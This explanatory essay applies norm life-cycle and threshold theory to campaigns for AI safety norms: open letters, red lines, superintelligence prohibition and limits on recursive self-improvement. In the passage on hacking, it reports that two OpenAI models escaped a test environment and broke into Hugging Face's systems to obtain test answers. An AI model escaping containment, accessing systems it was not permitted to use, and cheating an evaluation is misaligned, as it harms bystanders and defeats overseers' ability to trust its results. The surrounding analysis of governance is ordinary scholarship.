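# How norms about acceptable AI development spread, from campaigners to companies and states

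## What a norm is and the three stages of its spread

In political science, a norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states, doctors or companies. Women's right to vote, the end of legal slavery and the immunity of medical staff in war all began as the demands of a few campaigners, and hardly anyone disputes them today. Campaigners, researchers and some officials are now trying to establish norms for the companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Their demands mostly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and range from safety tests before release to a ban on certain kinds of system.

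The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink gave the best-known account of how a norm travels from campaigners to states in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They described a life cycle with three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) draws on their work to propose that scholars study norm entrepreneurs, the people who promote new norms, in AI.

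### What counts as a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink's definition above is narrower than it looks. In *What Isn't a Norm?*, the political scientist Jurkovich (2019) broke it into three parts: a sense that someone ought to do something, a particular actor who ought to do it, and a particular action. A community must also share the expectation, which must be specific enough to identify a violator. Jurkovich argues that if any part is missing, scholars are studying something other than a norm.

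A common behavior is only a habit if people don't feel that they ought to do it. Many American adults drink coffee in the morning, but nobody shames those who don't. If people agree that something ought to happen but not who should do it, they share a moral principle rather than a norm. A whole city may agree that nobody should have to live on the streets, but that principle doesn't make anyone in particular responsible for housing people. When people go on sleeping outdoors, residents may be sad about it but have no one to blame. Jurkovich thinks "sustainable development", which governments have endorsed in international agreements, has changed their conduct less than the life cycle would lead one to expect because they never settled who must do what.

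An act can also be good without being obligatory. If a woman sponsors a child in Rwanda, a friend may admire her for it but would not have reproached her for not doing so. States treat one another in the same way. In April 2017, forty-one donors, most of them states, pledged six billion dollars in humanitarian aid for Syria. Donors often fail to pay what they pledge, and Jurkovich doubts that other states penalize them for it. A promise that nobody expects the promiser to keep is poor evidence of a norm. Signing a treaty may be no better, since some governments ratify human rights conventions with no intention of complying. Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the example of Saudi Arabia, a party to the convention on eliminating discrimination against women.

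Laws and norms only partly overlap. A law exists once a legislature has passed it, even if hardly anyone knows of it or agrees with it, whereas a norm exists only to the extent that a group shares it. Students in Jurkovich's college dormitory broke American law when they streamed films without paying, and nobody there disapproved. The United States has ratified the UN Convention Against Torture, but in a 2016 Reuters poll 63 percent of American respondents thought torture was often or sometimes justified, and only 15 percent thought it never was. Governments could still share a norm against torture even if the public doesn't, so any claim about a norm has to specify the group. Conversely, programmers share firm ideas about what good software looks like, most of which have no legal standing. Campaigners still want laws because states can enforce them and statutes usually specify who must do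 what.

A single actor also cannot create a norm by announcing it. In Finnemore's view, the United States did not create a norm against hacking for commercial gain by speaking out against the practice. One began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

### How to tell that a norm exists

Nobody can observe a shared expectation directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of norms in what people say. People who feel bound by a standard justify themselves when they depart from it, and other people criticise them, and both the justifications and the criticism are recorded in speeches and official papers. Researchers who inferred a norm only from most states doing the same thing could not use it to explain that behaviour, since the behaviour would be their only evidence for the norm.

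Finnemore and Sikkink use the American position on anti-personnel landmines as an example. In September 1997 negotiators in Oslo were drafting a treaty to ban the weapon, and the United States declined to sign. A White House fact sheet, *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997), described the security situation on the peninsula as unique and set the goal of having alternatives ready by 2006. On the same day President Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, regretted that he could not "in good conscience" add the country's name, and explained why. Finnemore and Sikkink reason that without a norm against the mines, the government would not have needed to mention or justify them.

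The norm appeared in the reasons the United States gave, although its practice in Korea did not change. The government had not joined the treaty but was measuring its own conduct against it. In a later volume of the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton reported near the end of his presidency that the country had destroyed more than 3.3 million mines, meant to stop using them outside Korea by 2003, and aimed to join the treaty by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives.

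Jurkovich doubts that justifications are good evidence of a norm. People give moral reasons even for good deeds that nobody required of them, so a researcher who counts phrases like "it was the right thing to do" will find norms where there are none. On this view, the test is whether others shame or punish an actor who fails to comply. The objection is strongest against explanations of good conduct. The American statements of 1997 explained a refusal, and a government that excuses a refusal at such length presumably expects blame for it. Those statements are better evidence of a norm than praise for the donors to Syria, though a careful study would look for the blame as well. Jurkovich's test is harder to apply when a norm is so settled that almost nobody breaks it. Researchers then have few breaches to study, and Finnemore and Sikkink observe that conformity passes without comment, so the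 strongest norms may leave the least evidence.

### The life cycle stage by stage

Different people promote a norm at different stages of its spread, and for different reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink built their model around those differences.

| Stage | Actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
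| Cascade | States that already accept the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | The adopting governments' wish for legitimacy, conformity and esteem | Socialization, through praise, criticism, sanctions and imitation |
| Internalization | Professions and bureaucracies | Little conscious motive, because the conduct seems natural | Professional training and habit |

Emergence begins with norm entrepreneurs, people or organisations that try to persuade others to accept a new norm. The protection of the wounded in war goes back to one of them, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped to found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. Finnemore and Sikkink find such work very hard to explain without reference to empathy, altruism or devotion to an idea. But they think entrepreneurs often act on a new view of their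 own interests, rather than against those interests, and have to persuade others to share it. Most women did not at first share the suffragists' belief that they needed the vote, and the Red Cross had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

A new norm has to compete with existing ones, so campaigners may have to violate the existing norms. Suffragettes broke the windows of government buildings, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike. Campaigners also need a platform. Some set up their own organisation, while others work within an existing one, whose staff then filter the message. At the World Bank, many economists resisted norms about meeting the basic needs of the poor because they could not put numbers on the costs and benefits.

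Emergence ends at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, this rarely happens before about one-third of states have adopted it. By then the norm has usually entered treaties or an organisation's rules, which make clear what counts as a breach and how others should respond.

After the tipping point, governments adopt the norm quickly, some even when nobody at home is asking for it. States that have already adopted it, along with international organisations and campaign networks, press the rest by praising, criticising and monitoring them, and sometimes by imposing sanctions. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore consider "contagion" too passive a word for this process. Scholars call it socialization, the induction of newcomers into the ways of a group. The Red Cross, which had campaigned for the first Geneva Convention, took the lead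 in teaching it. It helped states teach the rules to their soldiers, and it recorded and publicised violations.

Finnemore and Sikkink explain why governments give way in terms of identity. Once enough states have adopted a norm, including enough of those that matter most for the issue, following it becomes part of being a state in good standing, or a liberal or European one. A government may then conform for legitimacy, partly because its own citizens judge it by what other countries say about it. It may also conform to show that it belongs, or because its leaders want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves. The evidence for these last two motives comes largely from psychology, where people in some experiments make plainly false statements to avoid deviating from a group. Finnemore and Sikkink concede that generalising from individuals to states is difficult.

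In the internalization stage, people conform to a norm almost automatically and no longer discuss alternatives. Professional training contributes to this. Medical schools teach doctors to value life above all else, while armies teach soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. As professionals fill government departments and international organisations, policy should come to reflect what their professions regard as proper. Repetition also contributes, because officials who work together for years on technical tasks develop habits of trust, and their sense of what is normal can shift without anyone intending it.

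### Women's suffrage

Women's suffrage is the model's clearest numerical example. Finnemore and Sikkink count from the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848, an early women's rights meeting in the United States. An international suffrage association followed only in 1904. By 1930, twenty states had adopted women's suffrage, and some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. The pace rose about tenfold, from about one state every four years to more than two a year. If we count from New Zealand's law of 1893 instead, the early pace is about one state every two years, and the increase is four- or fivefold.

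The change in causes matters more to the model than the change in speed. *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship* (1997), by Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, analysed how 133 countries adopted women's suffrage between 1890 and 1990. It found that national political factors lost influence over the twentieth century while international links gained it. Finnemore and Sikkink take their threshold of 1930 from this work. Before that date, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries did so with no domestic pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland came first, and great powers such as the United States and Britain followed ten to twenty years later.

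The political scientist Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, gives reasons to be less confident in this account. By Teele's count, more than thirty countries had given women the vote on equal terms by 1930, which would put the twentieth adoption, and so the supposed tipping point, somewhat earlier. Part of the difference may come from how one counts the countries that the Soviet Union absorbed. Teele also notes that nobody has good cross-national data on the size of suffrage movements over time, so the claim about domestic pressure rests on weaker data than the adoption dates do.

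A more serious difficulty is why the later adopters adopted the norm. In 28 percent of the countries that enfranchised women, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed the change, most often in sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and the Pacific. These countries adopted the norm without domestic pressure, as the model predicts, but they did so on command, and peer pressure may have played no part. In another 44 percent, women gained the vote gradually, after some men already had it. Teele finds that politicians in these countries tended to act when they faced competition and expected women's votes to help their party, as Québec's Liberals did in 1939. Domestic politics clearly still mattered after 1930. Teele does accept that the international consensus had considerable influence after the Second World War. Since 1950, every new constitution that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same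 terms, which fits internalization very well.

### Norms that stall

Finnemore and Sikkink say that many emergent norms never reach a tipping point, and give temperance as an example. Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage also organised a powerful movement against alcohol, but that movement never won a critical mass. One explanation, which Sikkink had developed with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread unusually well between cultures when they protect innocent people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. In 2017 Finnemore thought that failure might be the most common outcome, since gatekeepers can keep a proposal off the agenda. Established norms can weaken too. Over the twentieth century states stopped recognising territory won by force, but after Russia's seizure of Crimea Finnemore wondered whether even that norm was in flux.

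It is hard to know how often norms fail, because Finnemore and Sikkink built their model from existing case studies, and the ones they rely on most, suffrage and the laws of war, are successes. They admit that scholars have no theory of why tipping happens and no criteria for predicting where or when it will. Later critics argued that the model gives too little weight to people who resist a new norm. The model is safer to use for describing past cascades than for predicting new ones.

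### Four candidate norms for AI

Four of the many proposals for governing AI development are worth following closely. They are candidate norms, because a proposal becomes a norm only when a group shares it.

- A developer ought to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it, and to let evaluators from outside the company take part. Developers would have to hold back launches until the tests had finished, and to open unreleased models to strangers.
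- A developer ought to report serious incidents involving its models. Companies would have to disclose failures they might prefer to keep quiet, and a government office or industry body would have to receive the reports and act on them.
- A developer ought to stop when it cannot show that a model is safe. Company leaders and their investors would have to give up revenue, and perhaps a lead over rivals.
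- Nobody ought to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, until its makers have shown it to be safe. Every company and government with the means to try would have to refrain, and states would have to restrain the companies on their territory.

By Jurkovich's definition, some of the four proposed norms are closer to being norms than others. The testing norm specifies who must do what, and outsiders can often spot a breach because the model is on sale and no outside evaluator has seen it. Incident reporting needs an agreed meaning of "serious", and outsiders can't see an incident that a company successfully hides. The stopping norm also specifies who must act, but somebody must decide whether the company has shown its model to be safe, and if the company decides, violators will be hard to find. The prohibition on superintelligence, stated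 without further detail, resembles the principle that nobody should have to live on the streets, which doesn't specify who must act. It needs agreement on who must refrain and who judges the proof of safety.

Any of the four could also remain an optional good deed, which companies are praised for doing but not criticised for omitting. Scholars who stress the form of a norm hold that clear and specific ones do better, which favours testing. Keck and Sikkink thought norms against bodily harm to innocent people were especially effective when a short causal chain links the act to the harm. This condition weakens the support their argument gives to the prohibition on superintelligence. That prohibition concerns the largest number of potential victims, but the chain between training a model and a catastrophe is long, and experts dispute most of its links.

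## How norm entrepreneurs put AI risk on the agenda

Campaigners can choose which harms to talk about and what to call them, though they can't shorten the chain of events between training a model and a catastrophe. Finnemore and Sikkink treat these choices as a large part of what norm entrepreneurs do in the emergence stage. The public may hardly see something as a problem until somebody finds the words to present it as one.

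### How a cause gets a hearing

Successful campaigns tend to go through roughly the same steps, although campaigners often take several at once. A campaign begins when somebody names a problem that most people don't regard as one. The laws of war allow an army, within limits, to carry out an attack that it expects will kill civilians, and the army owes the victims nothing. Marla Ruzicka, an American aid worker, thought that armies should compensate them. As the political scientist Charli Carpenter recounted on the blog Duck of Minerva, the organisation that took up the cause after Ruzicka's death asked governments and generals for "amends", a word that suits a harm that broke no law.

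Campaigners also have to frame the problem by interpreting it in a way that fits what the audience already believes. Opponents of female genital cutting made little progress while they called it "female circumcision", because many people value male circumcision. They gained supporters once they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. The new name also connected their cause to human rights norms that governments had already accepted. Scholars call it grafting when campaigners present a new norm as an extension of an established one. Finnemore and Sikkink stress that such connections are seldom obvious and that campaigners have to build them.

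The campaign then needs an organisation as its platform. Small networks can rarely force a powerful state to act, so they depend on persuasion. An organisation helps by gathering information and getting it to journalists and officials. A standing body such as the World Bank can also put pressure on poor countries.

Large organisations whose support would make a cause a public issue can ignore it for years, even if it is well framed and has its own organisation. Carpenter calls these large organisations gatekeepers. Carpenter's *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011) examines why campaigners have won bans on some weapons while at least as many comparable weapons have drawn no campaign. It attributes the difference less to entrepreneurs or states than to the best-connected organisations in the network, which decide what the rest will work on.

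For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014), Carpenter and colleagues held focus groups with practitioners in human security, the field concerned with protecting people rather than states, and asked how leading organisations choose their issues. The participants mentioned five kinds of influence: the qualities of the entrepreneur, the qualities of the organisation that might adopt the issue, the wider political context, the nature of the issue, and relations within the network. When they assessed specific proposals, they relied mostly on the last two. The researchers concluded that network relations matter most, because they affect how leading organisations see both the issue and the people promoting it.

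Practitioners in focus groups may not accurately describe how they make their choices. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study of disarmament campaigns, *Targeting lethal weapons* (2019), gives a less flattering explanation. It found that individual staff members steer their organisations towards issues that suit their own expertise and career plans. If either explanation is right, a campaigner outside the network needs a contact inside a large organisation.

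Carpenter's cases show how much that contact can matter. A small group of roboticists and other experts had warned about autonomous weapons since the mid-2000s, but according to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, other campaigners virtually ignored them. Human Rights Watch took up the issue with a report in 2012, and by April 2013 a coalition had launched an international campaign. By contrast, the main human rights organisations have paid little attention to opponents of infant male circumcision, although doctors circumcise nearly three million baby boys a year, often without anaesthetic.

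### What AI campaigners have asked for

Open letters have been AI campaigners' favourite tool, much as petitions were for the British campaign against the slave trade. The signature counts below are hard to compare because some organisers invited only prominent people or organisations, while others let anyone sign. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) and Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) give launch-day counts for the two 2025 statements.

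| Date | Initiative and organiser | Request | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles, Future of Life Institute | Follow 23 principles on research, ethics and long-term risk | Several thousand |
| March 2023 | Pause letter, Future of Life Institute | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | More than 30,000 |
| May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk, Center for AI Safety | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 350 at launch |
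| 22 September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, CeSIA and partners | Agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026 | More than 200 people and 70 organisations at launch; later more than 300 and 90 |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until science and the public support it | More than 800 at launch; later more than 1,000 |
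| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, staff of AI companies | Help to develop the means of slowing AI development | More than 1,200 |
| 24 September 2026 | Statement on RSI, AI Safety Connect and partners | Limit AI that improves itself until this is safe | 22 organisations and 9 individuals by 28 September |

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, organised three of the seven. Its Asilomar principles, named after the Californian conference centre where researchers discussed them, relied on researchers to follow them voluntarily. One was that systems able to improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures. Nine years later, governments faced demands to address the same concern.

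Jurkovich's three parts of a norm help explain why the two appeals of 2023 had such different results. The pause letter named an actor (every AI laboratory), an action (stopping certain training runs) and an obligation, so anyone could see that no laboratory had complied. The extinction statement was a single sentence that gave nobody a task, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all signed it. The comparison suggests that campaigners gain signatures by not assigning anyone a duty.

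The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried to turn a shared concern into a rule. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies had promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The call's organisers objected that nothing stopped a company from setting its threshold too high or setting none, which penalised careful companies. They wanted states to set common limits, but left scientists and diplomats to decide what those limits should be.

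The organisers' examples of possible red lines build on existing norms. The United States and China had already agreed to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and UNESCO's members had rejected AI for social scoring. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, so the organisers suggested a ban on deploying AI that helps people make them. A new norm may inherit the weaknesses of the one it builds on. One reader of the announcement pointed out that the biological weapons treaty was a poor model, given its weak verification and the Soviet Union's violations. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had asked for enforcement and verification because of it.

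The campaigners used the United Nations to publicise their call. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which led the effort, reports that the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a high-level meeting of the General Assembly, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised it in the Security Council the same week (CeSIA, 2025). The organisers counted 300 media mentions. Some of the team had expected to finish the project in ten days, and even the most realistic estimate was too short by a factor of ten.

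The Statement on Superintelligence made a narrower demand and drew a broader coalition. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026) reported for the Future of Life Institute, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the signatories included the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser and Prince Harry. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* soon put their number above 1,000. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

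ControlAI, a London campaign group, takes the same demand to legislators. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* summarises the group's Canadian statement, which compares the danger to nuclear war and asks Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in arms control. Liberal members of parliament, including Judy Sgro and Jonathan Wilkinson, signed it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), published in Time, ControlAI's leader, Andrea Miotti, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

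The September 2026 statement concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) objects that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" and asks governments to turn those limits into one threshold that independent bodies can verify. It also calls for an authority that can require developers to show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would choose the scope of their own tests and publish the results, and companies would have to report serious incidents publicly. The statement thus includes versions of the testing, reporting and stopping norms, and its central request would slow the most direct route to superintelligence.

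Four days later, Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, called for immediate pressure on the companies themselves in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026). He was replying to a declaration on control of frontier AI that more than 27 heads of state and government had issued and that the civil-society groups had also welcomed.

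In Carpenter's terms, the list of 22 organisations is a weak point. Nearly all of them specialise in AI safety or AI governance, and none is a major human rights or humanitarian organisation of the kind that rescued the campaign against autonomous weapons. There are signs of interest outside the field. The signatories mention that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had asked companies to limit RSI. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, have called for urgent action on AI in the name of peace, human rights and the rule of law. Mary Robinson, a founding member of the Elders and former president of Ireland, signed both 2025 statements, and Carpenter's research gives reason to look for personal ties like this one.

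### Testing the bodily-harm hypothesis on AI

Finnemore and Sikkink find some support in the history of smoking and drinking for Keck and Sikkink's two conditions, bodily harm to innocent people and a short causal chain. Norms against both habits gained force once people learned that second-hand smoke harms bystanders and alcohol harms unborn children, neither of whom chose the risk.

There is also evidence against the claim. Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the ban on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons are no more terrible than others that states still use. Infant circumcision meets both of Keck and Sikkink's conditions better than most causes do, but the gatekeepers passed it over. At best, the conditions improve a norm's chances. Campaigners have described the dangers of AI in at least four ways, which can be compared only roughly because nobody has run a controlled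 test and the campaigns differ in more than their framing.

Child safety fits the conditions best, because the victims are children and a single conversation can link a chatbot to the harm. Framing AI risk as a matter of child safety has also reached politicians who might not have responded to talk of superintelligence. In March 2026 Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. But a company could meet every demand made in the name of child safety and still build more powerful models as before. A form for families to report harm, for example, doesn't require a company to report that a frontier model has escaped its test environment.

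Hacking involves a short causal chain but no bodily harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face had no part in the test, so it was a bystander, like a second-hand smoker. Finnemore and Sikkink expect shocks such as wars and depressions to create openings for new norms, and this smaller shock seems to have had some of that effect. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three American state laws called this kind of behaviour a warning shot and extended the causal chain from one company's servers to the systems that keep society running.

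On Keck and Sikkink's view, the theft of test answers should not have moved anyone very much. It did, which suggests that a short causal chain may matter more than the kind of harm, at least among lawmakers and engineers. But most of these people were already worried, so the incident may have prompted them to speak rather than changed their minds. Hacking also suits the candidate norms better than child safety does, because an escape during a test is a reason to test more carefully and to report what happened.

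Job losses meet neither condition well, since unemployment is rarely a bodily harm and economists can argue for years about whether AI caused a given layoff. But they directly concern a great many voters. *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, takes replacement at work as its theme, alongside childhood, family and faith. Yet its first group of demands is about control: an off-switch, no self-replicating systems, and a prohibition on superintelligence in nearly the same terms as the 2025 statement. The campaign used the worry about jobs to gain support for a norm that has little to do with employment. People who sign because they are worried about jobs may lose interest if the jobs survive.

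Extinction is the most extreme bodily harm, but it also involves the longest causal chain. The best evidence of how governments respond to this frame comes from the red lines campaign. Asked why the call did not mention extinction, one of its organisers explained that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. Early trials with signatories had shown that "losing meaningful human control" was more concrete for policymakers and the public. This is a clear case of what Finnemore and Sikkink describe, in which norm entrepreneurs calculate shrewdly in the service of their principles. ControlAI's experience in Canada points the other way, since members of parliament signed a text that explicitly mentioned extinction. Backbench legislators may risk less by signing than heads of state do.

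The organiser also described loss of control as a precursor to most of the worst outcomes. Focusing on a precursor shortens the causal chain, and the campaign to limit RSI shortens it further by objecting to something that companies do now. However, it is hard to define what the limit should prohibit. One commenter on the red lines announcement noted that AI companies already use AI to write code, help design hardware and evaluate models, and that a company might comply with a rule against fully autonomous self-improvement by having a person approve whatever the system proposes. A rule about RSI is of little use until someone settles such details, which a campaign against extinction doesn't have to do.

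### Company leaders and staff as campaigners

Norm entrepreneurs usually try to change other people's behaviour, but in AI some of the most prominent ones run or work for the companies whose behaviour is at issue. On 28 July 2026, days after the Hugging Face disclosure, staff of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow AI progress deliberately and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

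The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Experts explained that no company can credibly slow down alone, since less cautious rivals would go ahead, so a neutral party has to verify that all of them are slowing at once. By Jurkovich's standard, the letter created no duty that anyone at these companies could violate. It may still matter to a later norm, because a company whose leaders have asked for the means to carry out a verified slowdown will find it harder to call one unthinkable.

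Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Days earlier, an Anthropic employee had quit over safety concerns, according to the New York Times report in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Two of Amodei's main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, responded favourably.

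The political communication scholar Dave Karpf was less impressed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company in the lead benefits if every company has to hold its position. Karpf therefore asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

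A campaigner can have a stake in the outcome and still be sincere. Finnemore and Sikkink found entrepreneurs who had come to see their own interests differently, and a chief executive who fears an accident may be one of them. What insiders give up is better evidence of their sincerity than what they write. A researcher who resigns over the issue gives stronger evidence than one who signs a statement that requires nothing of their employer. For a company leader, the most informative test would be whether they support a binding rule that somebody else enforces and that constrains their own company first.

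### Does the extinction frame serve the industry?

Critics of framing AI as an extinction risk think this has protected AI companies from regulation. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, a journalist at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Tobacco executives delayed rules on smoking by demanding more research into known harms. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives get the same result by warning of enormous harms that have not happened, and that these warnings make discrimination and deepfakes look trivial and present the technology's makers as the only people able to control it.

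The evidence is mainly about timing. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In March 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, executives including Musk signed the pause letter, but none of them then paused. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Kayser-Bril adds that von der Leyen soon pushed to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doesn't believe the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked.

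One can accept this chronology but doubt the explanation. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present harms such as discrimination as well as added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. An executive who signs a letter and doesn't pause may be a hypocrite, or may be waiting for others to pause too. The episode does show the reach of company leaders. The roboticists who opposed autonomous weapons waited years for a gatekeeper to take up their cause, while the head of the European Commission cited the extinction statement in a speech less than four months after its publication.

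Parts of the industry also dislike the frame. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, one from the investor Marc Andreessen, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms. Andreessen dismisses cautious people as Luddites and sees regulation as an obstacle to progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev share some of Kayser-Bril's unease, since they think people who treat superintelligence as inevitable favour control by experts over democratic debate. But they accuse the other two camps of a similar fatalism. Their comparison of one text per camp shows how the stories differ, but not how much any of them has changed policy.

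Campaigners also no longer separate future harms from present ones, if they ever did. The 2026 statement on RSI lists loss of control first, followed by the manipulation of children and human rights violations, and calls for liability and an enforcement authority rather than voluntary rules. Amodei responds to critics that Anthropic has pressed for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture.

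The Future of Life Institute takes the risk of extinction seriously but does not accept that answer. In November 2026 it publicised a statement against Anthropic whose signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of Musk's company xAI. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's executives of warning the public about extinction while promoting their lead in self-improving AI to investors. The institute added that Anthropic had abandoned a promise to pause unsafe development and had withheld support from a Californian safety bill until legislators removed key provisions. Finnemore and Sikkink regard exposing such gaps between words and deeds as a standard technique of norm entrepreneurs. Here campaigners used the extinction frame against a company that had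 helped to spread it.

Kayser-Bril and Tegmark describe nearly the same conduct by companies but disagree about whether the danger is real. That conduct can't settle the question, because a company that believed its own warnings but feared its rivals would behave much like one that didn't believe them. Staff beliefs are slightly better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that people there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above ten percent within a decade. Statements like his weaken the claim that the fear is a sales technique, but they don't show that the fear is justified, or that politicians who share it will spend less effort on the harms AlgorithmWatch cares about.

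## Threshold models and experiments on tipping points

A company that fears its rivals may keep racing regardless of how dangerous it thinks AI is, because its best choice depends on what the others do. Sociologists and economists use threshold models to describe such decisions and to show how a group can fail to adopt a norm that most of its members would accept. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) set out the model, with a riot as the main example.

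In Granovetter's model of a riot, each person weighs the benefits of joining against the costs, which fall as the riot grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter. A person's threshold is the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins. Thresholds range from zero for instigators to 100 percent for people who would never riot. People with the same threshold can hold different opinions, since a keen supporter with a job to lose may wait as long as an indifferent person with nothing to lose. Granovetter thought the model would also fit strikes, the spread of birth control in Korean villages, and people walking out of a boring lecture. For a norm, an actor's threshold is the share of others who must adopt a practice before that actor does.

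### The crowd of 100

Let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by time t, and let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If 60 percent of a crowd is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step is the share of people with a threshold of 60 percent or less. In general,

r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops where F(r) = r, because everyone whose threshold has been reached has joined.

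Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom would join a riot once a certain number of others had. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, and the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what their group does. *Threshold Models of Collective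 Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everybody has a threshold of one. All of them are eager to act, but nobody does, because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

### Where the critical mass lies

An even distribution of thresholds is unrealistic, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve. He kept the average threshold of the 100 people at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds spread around the average. With a small standard deviation, the riot stopped at about six people or fewer. Once the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2, nearly everyone rioted. As it rose further, the number of rioters slowly fell towards 50.

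A plot of F(r) against r shows why the jump occurs. The curve is S-shaped, and the riot can settle only where the curve meets the diagonal line F(r) = r. When the spread is small, they meet at three points: near the bottom, in the middle, and near the top. A riot that starts from nothing stops at the lowest of these points. As the spread grows, the lowest and middle points move together, merge and vanish, and the riot then grows until it is almost complete.

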